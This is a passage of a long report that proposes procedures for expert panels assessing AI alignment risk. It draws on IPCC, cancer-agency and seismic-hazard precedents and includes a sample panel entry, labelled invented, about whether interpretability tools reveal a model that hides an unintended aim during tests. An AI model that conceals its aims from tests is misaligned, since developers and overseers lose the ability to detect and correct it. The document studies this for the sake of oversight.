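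Anthropic's loss of the veto is an improvement. The headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. But a company that can remove the evidence doesn't need a veto, and the limits on redaction are looser than they may sound. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require redactions of "certain sensitive findings". For its study of research speed, METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information.

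Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, as they disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

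That is a respectable reason, and someone who worries about a race between AI companies might support it. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. To address this, METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, although METR admits that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

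Redaction needn't be this damaging. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, of METR, wrote that none of them affected its conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says it notes every case where redacted information was important to its conclusions. The most useful precedent may be a March 2026 review for which METR (2026) read the unredacted version of another Anthropic report and judged the redactions against set criteria. The people running an alignment assessment could ask for such a review every time, preferably from someone who hadn't done the evaluation.

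Some critics think Anthropic's evaluators are too close to the company for these safeguards to work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

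METR's published record doesn't look like that of a captured evaluator. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once. But it has also agreed with the overall verdict in each of the 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here. We would expect that agreement if the risk was low, but also if METR was reluctant to risk its access. A case in which METR rejected a verdict and still kept its access would be better evidence that it hasn't been captured.

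### Bargaining over the wording

Governments have much more practice than companies at influencing an assessment's wording. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which reports on such meetings, recorded who objected to what when governments met in July and August 2021 to approve the summary of the IPCC's physical science report. *Uncertainty* reproduces some of the exchanges.

Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the opening finding on human influence. Delegates compromised by writing that people had warmed the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". India suggested that confidence in human influence varied across the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The authors agreed, and "unequivocal" stayed in the text.

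In another exchange, Saudi Arabia wanted to keep "main" and avoid "dominant" in a sentence about the cause of the warming. The delegate argued that "dominant" wasn't a calibrated term and that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". As recorded, this argument confuses the share of the warming caused by greenhouse gases with scientists' confidence in that finding. Scientists can be more than 90% sure that greenhouse gases cause more than 50% of the warming. A delegate can use the panel's own vocabulary to weaken a sentence, even if the argument doesn't make sense.

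Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land will keep warming more than the ocean surface. The authors explained that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference.

These changes were small, and the scientists did not give way on the important points. The approval of the 2014 summary on cutting emissions went worse. Governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures showed emissions growing rapidly in upper-middle-income countries, which include China, and several developing countries feared that the grouping would count against them in the climate negotiations due to finish in Paris the next year. Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had also cut almost 75% of the summary's section on that subject,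 because any sentence that made one government uncomfortable had to be removed.

The scientists disagreed about the figures. Navroz Dubash and two other authors argued in *Science* that a choice of categories is never politically neutral, and that the panel should have prepared several ways of presenting the data. They have a point, but the deletion left readers of the summary without any version of the figures. The figures remained in the longer report, which governments couldn't edit. That report is the panel's main protection for its evidence, although few officials read it.

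Some of the influence leaves no record. *Uncertainty* describes authors who anticipate the objections and decide beforehand which statements are worth defending in the summary. An alignment panel with the same procedure would probably lose its most important forecasts first. Under the climate panel's rules, the claim that future systems will seek power can't be given a confidence level, so any delegate who disliked the claim could insist that it have one and then propose deleting the sentence.

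Defenders of line-by-line approval reply that it binds governments to the findings. A government that has accepted every sentence can't easily deny the science later, and negotiators can start from a text that every government has approved. The argument is serious, but the commitment can be weak. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming, though the United States added that its acceptance didn't mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

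The two international AI assessments avoid this bargaining, but governments are less committed to the findings as a result. A government that voted against the UN panel and had no say in the wording of its report hasn't endorsed anything it could later be held to. For alignment, that tradeoff seems reasonable, because governments can only discuss a disputed finding and decide how to respond if bargaining hasn't removed it from the report.

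### Who pays for alignment research

A few donors have provided much of the philanthropic money for alignment. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and was probably the field's largest funder. The sums have grown quickly, and METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the number of important donors may not have grown with the total.

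Some of the donors also have ties to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. A researcher who has never worked for an AI company may therefore depend on funding from someone who invested in one. The same donors can affect who takes part in studies of the field. Open Philanthropy's staff, for example, recommended some of the worried participants for the adversarial collaboration it funded.

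The field is also small enough that a panel member may well have sought a job or a grant from someone whose work the panel is judging. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, slightly fewer than the IPCC picked as authors and review editors for its current cycle.

Little research seems to address whether this concentration changes what alignment researchers conclude. The closest study, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, covers academics who work on AI more generally. In it, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the funding strategies of large technology companies with those of the tobacco industry and examined the CVs of 135 AI faculty members at four leading universities. Of the 83 whose funding they could determine, 48 (58%) had received money from a large technology company. Among 33 who had worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie to such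 a company, counting ties such as internships and joint appointments.

The 58% figure is uncertain because the Abdallas couldn't determine the funding of 52 of the 135 people, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 74%. They counted funding over a whole career, so a student fellowship from years ago counts the same as a large current grant. Four elite universities also can't represent academic AI research as a whole. Most importantly, the Abdallas didn't test whether people with company funding reached different conclusions from people without it.

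In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero looked at 106 review articles about the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it wasn't harmful, compared with ten of the other 75. All of them were reviewing the same body of research, which suggests that a careful reading of the literature may not protect an assessment from its authors' interests. The comparison with alignment is imperfect, since the tobacco industry deliberately looked for sympathetic scientists, and some AI companies pay people to publish evidence that their own models misbehave. But the precedent is strong enough that the burden of proof should fall on those who say funding doesn't matter.

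### What conflict-of-interest rules cover

The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council recommended one. Authors, review editors and the panel's elected officers disclose their interests on a form, which the panel keeps confidential. Normally, someone with a conflict they can't resolve may not serve. The panel can make an exception for a person whose contribution is unique, but it must then disclose the conflict publicly. A strong opinion counts as a conflict only if the person stands to gain from it.

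The resolution that founded the UN's AI panel requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. This rule and the cap on members from one employer would together expose a simple case of company influence, but they don't create a limited role for people who have a conflict but know something important.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the part of the World Health Organization that judges whether substances cause cancer, lets experts with a conflict of interest attend its meetings as "invited specialists". They can answer questions and share what they know, but they may not write about the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. The agency publishes the list of participants before each meeting, so outsiders can object in time.

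Even these rules have a gap, because a disclosure form can't list interests that an assessor acquires later. At the agency's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate, one invited specialist was a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for an environmental group. The agency had limited the scientist's role because of an existing interest. The meeting classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and law firms with claims against its manufacturer later paid the scientist as a consultant. In alignment, assessors and company researchers often have the same skills, so an assessor's next employer may be one of the companies under assessment. Banning assessors from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

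### What excluding everyone with a stake would cost

The simplest safeguard would be to exclude anyone with a financial tie to an AI company. A rule covering any past or present tie would leave only one of the 33 AI ethics researchers in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. A rule limited to current pay would leave many more, but it would admit former employees who still own shares. The rule should probably exclude current employees and shareholders, because both have something to lose from an unfavourable finding.

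That line would still exclude many of the people with inside knowledge of the newest models. Suppose the question is whether an interpretability tool could find a model's hidden aim. The researcher who built the tool knows when it fails, which failures were never published, and whether the company tested it on its largest model. IARC's arrangement would let the panel question this researcher without giving the researcher a vote. The panel might misunderstand the answers, so the researcher should also be able to publish corrections next to the finding.

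This works less well for intellectual interests. People who have spent ten years arguing that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, or ridiculing the idea, have reputations to protect. Excluding both groups would leave people who haven't thought much about the subject. The climate panel's policy is sensible on this point. A better safeguard against capture by one faction is to choose members from several, let outsiders object to the list before work begins, and publish who proposed whom.

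If a panel needs members who have a financial stake, it can at least report its votes both with and without them. Suppose 20 people vote on whether the tool would probably find a hidden aim, and six of them work for AI companies. If all six say yes and the other 14 split evenly, the vote is 13 to 7 in favour overall and 7 to 7 without the company employees. The difference doesn't prove that the six are biased, because they may have seen results that the others haven't. The panel could ask them what those results are and whether an outside assessor may see them.

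## What would a workable process for alignment look like, step by step?

The closest precedent for a process that reports expert disagreement without trying to remove it comes from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, two large studies relied on expert judgement to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute then paid a committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to work out how such studies should use experts. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes the resulting procedure, which engineers still call SSHAC.

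### The earthquake procedure

A SSHAC team tries to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". According to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest defensible value to the highest. If defensible estimates of the chance that a tool will find a model's hidden aim ran from 5% to 90% and clustered at both ends, a report that gave only the middle would not meet this standard, because it would omit the spread and the clusters.

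The team leaves out of its range any interpretation it considers indefensible and explains why. The NRC warns against keeping such an interpretation with a tiny weight just to look inclusive. It also warns that experts who consider only published models may report too narrow a range. This is a serious risk in alignment because the most important systems don't exist yet.

Arguing for a view and weighing it are separate roles. Proponents present a model and defend it under questioning, while resource experts explain what a dataset can and can't support. Evaluators weigh all the models, including their own, and build the distribution. An evaluator can become a proponent for one session if everyone present knows, but must then go back to being impartial. The NRC reports that some people who switched roles revealed weaknesses in their own models or even proposed dropping them.

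Independent reviewers follow the study from its plan to its final report, because a serious omission found only at the end could mean repeating almost the whole study. They check that the evaluators considered the relevant views and justified their choices, but they don't have to agree with the distribution. The study isn't complete until they confirm this in a closure letter. The sponsor and the regulator can watch the workshops but usually may not speak until the end of the day.

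SSHAC studies come in four levels:

| Level | Evaluators | Reviewers | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | About two | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team | Two or more | One at a time, for example by phone |
| 3 | Five or more, who build one distribution together | Four to seven | Workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, who each build their own | Four to seven | Workshops, while a facilitator also meets each evaluator privately |

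The NRC compares the levels' costs only in relative terms. Costs rise most between Levels 2 and 3, because Level 3 adds people and workshops. A Level 3 study of the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State was a three-year project, according to Auburn University's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis of the Hanford Site, Eastern Washington*.

The final record lists the data, models and methods the team considered, and explains its choices in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculations. But the NRC advises teams not to write up their preliminary models at length, because people who have worked hard to defend an early view become reluctant to change it. It also suggests showing early results only as ratios, so that nobody adjusts their work to reach a familiar level of hazard. An alignment panel could similarly wait until members have rated every step before showing them the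 total probability of catastrophe their answers imply.

An alignment panel should model itself on Level 4, where each expert or team keeps a separate distribution, rather than on Levels 1 to 3, which produce a single shared one. The NRC acknowledges that no test can prove a shared distribution right. If a handful of alignment researchers could decide which views were defensible, whoever chose those researchers would largely decide the result. In Level 4, the facilitator combines the separate distributions, often with equal weights, but an alignment panel could skip that step and publish them all.

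### Writing the statements

The organisers should first collect claims from every school of thought. They should rewrite any that are too vague to rate, such as "Interpretability won't catch deceptive AI", to specify the kind of system, the conditions, a date and an outcome that an outsider could recognise. They should then ask five people who had no part in the drafting to restate each claim in their own words, and revise any claim whose restatements differ in meaning.

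SSHAC teams use early calculations to find the issues that affect the hazard most, then concentrate on those. Alignment organisers could similarly ask a dozen people for rough probabilities for each step of a threat model. If nearly everyone gives one step 80% but estimates for another range from 5% to 60%, the panel should spend its time on the second. Each such disputed step also needs a statement about a method that might prevent or detect it. Busy people will probably rate no more than twelve statements carefully.

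### Choosing 40 people

The organisers first have to compile a list of alignment researchers. It could include everyone who has written alignment papers, technical reports or widely discussed forum posts in the past three years, along with published critics of the main threat models. They should publish the list and the criteria for inclusion early enough for people to object. The field is small enough that they could send everyone on the list a ten-minute questionnaire.

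The questionnaire would cover a few questions that divide the field, such as whether ordinary training tends to give models lasting aims and whether the deception experiments show anything more than role-playing. The organisers would group people by their answers and draw panellists at random from each group, because organisers who chose the panellists themselves might favour the people they find most reasonable. Current employees of AI companies would take part as proponents or resource experts, without a vote, in line with the conflict-of-interest rules for cancer assessments.

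Giving small schools more seats than their share of the field distorts the totals, so the organisers also need to publish weighted results. Suppose a school makes up 10% of the field but has eight of the 40 seats. If all eight accept a statement and half of the other 32 do, 60% of the panel accepts it, but the estimate for the field is 55%. Even a simple random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on an evenly divided question. The panel is more useful for finding out people's reasons than for measuring how many hold each view, so the organisers should send the final statements to everyone on the list in a short survey.

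### Rating, arguing and rating again

Before seeing anyone else's answers, panellists privately rate the evidence for each statement as limited, medium or robust and estimate the probability that it is true. They give their reasons in only a sentence or two, so that they don't become attached to a long defence. They also answer seed questions about experiments due within a year. The organisers publish each person's scores on the seed questions next to their probabilities, but don't use the scores to weight the probabilities.

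For the next two weeks, panellists exchange reasons anonymously in writing. The organisers could show them the arguments first and the histogram afterwards, which may make them less inclined to follow the majority.

Statements that still divide the panel go to a live debate. Each proponent must summarise the opposing case to the other's satisfaction, as in an adversarial collaboration, and then answer the panel's questions. Before the session ends, the proponents try to agree on an experiment and write down what each would conclude from each possible result. The proponents speak under their own names, but the panellists' ratings stay anonymous.

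Panellists then rate the statements again in private, with their earlier answers in front of them, and the organisers draft the entries. At Level 2, the NRC requires outside experts to confirm in writing that the team recorded its conversations with them accurately. In the alignment assessment, proponents should likewise confirm in writing that the summaries of their arguments are accurate, since a dispute is hard to follow if one side's case is written by its opponents.

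The reviewers, who have followed the work since the project plan, check the draft and publish their comments with the organisers' replies. The data file has one row per panellist, with a random number instead of a name and the panellist's answers to every statement in both rounds. Anyone can use the file to check whether a panellist who accepts two premises also accepts the conclusion.

### One entry from start to finish

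A published entry might look like this one. The panel and all its figures are invented, but the two studies it cites are real.

> Suppose a model due for release in 2028 has a lasting aim that its developers did not intend, and hides it in tests. The developers' interpretability tools will reveal the aim before release.

| Probability that the tools reveal the aim | Panellists before discussion | Panellists after discussion |
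|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 9 | 12 |
| 21–40% | 8 | 6 |
| 41–60% | 6 | 3 |
| 61–80% | 10 | 13 |
| 81–100% | 7 | 6 |

After the discussion, 31 panellists rate the evidence as limited and 9 as medium, compared with 27 and 13 before. The studies' results also conflict, so the published rating is "limited evidence, low agreement".

Seven people changed bands, five down and two up. The discussion left the panel more divided, with only three people in the middle band, where the median falls.

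Eighteen panellists give 40% or less, with a median of 15%. Their best argument is that a convincing explanation of a model can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several kinds of interpretability tool can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions. Similarly, developers who hope to find a harmless aim in a model might find one that isn't there.

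Nineteen panellists give more than 60%, with a median of 75%. They argue that a lasting aim has to affect a model's behaviour in many situations, so it should leave traces in many places. They cite *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), in which individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

Both camps accept that interpretability tools can find some behaviours that researchers have planted. The crux is whether the tools can also find aims that nobody planted. The proponents agree on a test in which one team trains 20 models with a flawed reward that tends to produce an unintended aim, and confirms each aim from the model's behaviour. As controls, it trains 20 similar models with a sound reward. A second team, which doesn't know which models are which, looks for aims using only interpretability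 tools. The second team passes if it correctly describes at least 12 of the 20 unintended aims and reports one in no more than two of the sound models.

| Camp | Median now | If the team passes | If the team fails | Implied chance that the team passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 15% | 45% | 8% | 19% |
| More than 60% | 75% | 85% | 40% | 78% |

The last column treats each camp's medians as one person's answers. That person's estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think the result is, must average to their estimate today. The camps expect opposite results, and either result would narrow the gap between them, from 60 percentage points to 40 in one case and 32 in the other. If the team passes and another group repeats the result, the evidence rating rises to medium.

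Four of the nine panellists who preferred "medium" sign a minority statement:

> We reject the word "limited". Auditors have found planted behaviours in models they did not train. The panel discounts this because the behaviours were planted, but nobody has shown that planting them makes a difference. We would accept "limited" if the tools reported aims in more than five of the 20 sound models.

The majority replies that the dispute is about whether planting makes a difference, and that anyone relying on the tools to approve a release should have to answer that question. This entry would give a regulator good reason not to accept a clean interpretability report as sufficient evidence for release, and would show a funder which experiment to pay for.

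### A standard view challenged within weeks

If this panel had met in September 2026, it would probably have considered it close to settled that single neurons in a network often have several unrelated meanings. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes this as a major obstacle to understanding networks. Many researchers responded to the problem by training a second model to separate the concepts before trying to interpret them.

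In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence. In preliminary audits of one open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles). A project Cammarata started at OpenAI, published in 2023, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

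Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Raters might disagree about whether that is one job that grew or two separate jobs.

Within weeks, on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reported that neurons are sparse (few matter at a time), easy to describe and predictable. On 23 November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

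The reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), came five days later. It tested sparsity in 23 open models, whereas the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all came from one. The test measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

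A panel that asked whether neurons are "clean" would get a muddled answer, because these studies measured different things. It would need at least four statements:

- Most neurons have one main job. Cammarata's audits support this, but inneratom-ai hasn't tested it yet and plans a labelling study that will.
- A neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This could be true even of a neuron that means different things in different contexts.
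- Only a few neurons matter for each token. This is the claim that the reply disputes.
- Reading neurons improves safety work. The evidence is mixed, since Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even a firm answer on neurons might not apply to the newest commercial models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on models whose designs AI companies haven't published, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

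By the end of November, the panel should have withdrawn any "high agreement" rating from the old view, so an annual report published in October would have been out of date by Christmas. It would have been too early to give the new view that rating, because most of its support came from one company and one fellowship programme, and the most relevant independent test was still to come.

### Keeping entries up to date

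Medical researchers deal with fast-moving evidence by writing living systematic reviews. They search for new studies at set intervals, often every month, and revise the review when they find something important. The format suits questions that matter for decisions, remain uncertain and are likely to attract new evidence soon. Many alignment questions meet these conditions.

Frequent checking also creates false alarms. When there is no real effect, a single test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If researchers test ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 19%. An entry whose rating changed with every striking new result would mislead readers, so the panel should decide in advance what would change each rating, as in the invented entry.

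SSHAC has a useful rule for deciding how much of an existing study to redo when new information appears. Engineers first run a small Level 1 study with the new information and compare its result with that of the existing study. They may then keep the existing study, revise one part or replace it. They can also adapt a regional study to a particular site.

An alignment panel could have two staff members check the literature every month. If they found a serious challenge to an entry, they would mark it "under challenge" within days and link to the new work. The panel would then re-rate only that entry, ideally within six weeks. The same panelists should re-rate it, because a new group might give different ratings even if the evidence hadn't changed. Replacing a third of the panel each year would keep it from becoming closed to outsiders. A regulator could also adapt a general entry to one company's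 model by adding that model's test results, much as engineers adapt a regional study to a particular site.

### What AI tools could do

AI systems could take over much of the monthly search. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) discusses how the climate panel could use AI to find literature, synthesise it and explain the finished report. Each use has risks that would also affect an alignment assessment.

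A search tool restricted to databases of peer-reviewed work could miss blog and forum posts. This would be a bigger problem in alignment than in climate science, since several contributions to the neuron dispute were posts of this kind. Staff should check a random sample of what the tool rejects. If they read 200 rejected items and found nothing relevant, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of all rejected items were relevant. Among 10,000 rejected items, that could still be 150.

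When AI drafts the synthesis, the authors end up checking text they didn't write. Buck and colleagues suggest that a detailed log of the tool's steps could make its reasoning easier to trace, but they worry that authors may get used to workflows they can't inspect. They also consider giving each chapter an official AI version, with the chapter's authors explaining where they disagree with it. They think this might show the value of the authors' expertise but could also exhaust and demoralise them. For alignment, this seems worth trying on one or two entries. The AI version shouldn't supply any ratings, though, because it would be circular for AI systems to judge AI systems.

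Chatbots may also weaken the IPCC's careful wording about uncertainty when they summarise its reports. If an alignment panel puts the rating, the vote and the main condition in the same sentence as each finding, a summary is less likely to drop them.

Outsiders will have the same tools, so groups with an agenda could generate rival assessments from the same literature and claim that the official authors ignored better analysis. Publishing the search rules, the rejected items and each panellist's answers wouldn't prevent this, but it would let readers see where a rival assessment departed from the official one.

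### A light version and a full version

The whole process would be too much for a small organisation, which could start with something closer to a Level 2 study. The times and staff numbers here are rough estimates.

| | Light version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One threat model, five statements | Several threat models, twelve statements |
| Time to first publication | Two months | Nine months |
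| Staff | Two | Six |
| Panellists | 12, for about six hours each | 40, for about 40 hours each |
| Discussion | Written exchange and individual calls | Written exchange and three workshops |
| Reviewers | Two | Five |
| Main loss | Small schools of thought and live questioning | Speed, and members who can't spare a week |

A random sample of 12 people has a 28% chance of missing a school of thought that makes up a tenth of the field, compared with about 1.5% for a sample of 40. Sampling from each school separately would guarantee that every school is included, but one person can't show how much the members of a school disagree among themselves. The light version also has no live questioning, so it is less likely to reveal what a dispute is really about.

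A dispute like the one over neurons could begin and change direction several times before the full version was published. The full version would also need about 1,600 hours of the panellists' time, compared with about 70 for the light version. People who can't spare 40 hours would drop out, possibly including some who know the newest work best.

The NRC lets engineers add a workshop to a Level 2 study without taking on everything that Level 3 requires. The same compromise looks like the best way to begin in alignment. Two staff members could run the light version on the hidden-aim threat model and hold a single workshop on whichever statement divided the panel most. If the proponents still couldn't agree on a test, the organisers would find out in two months, before anyone paid for the full version.
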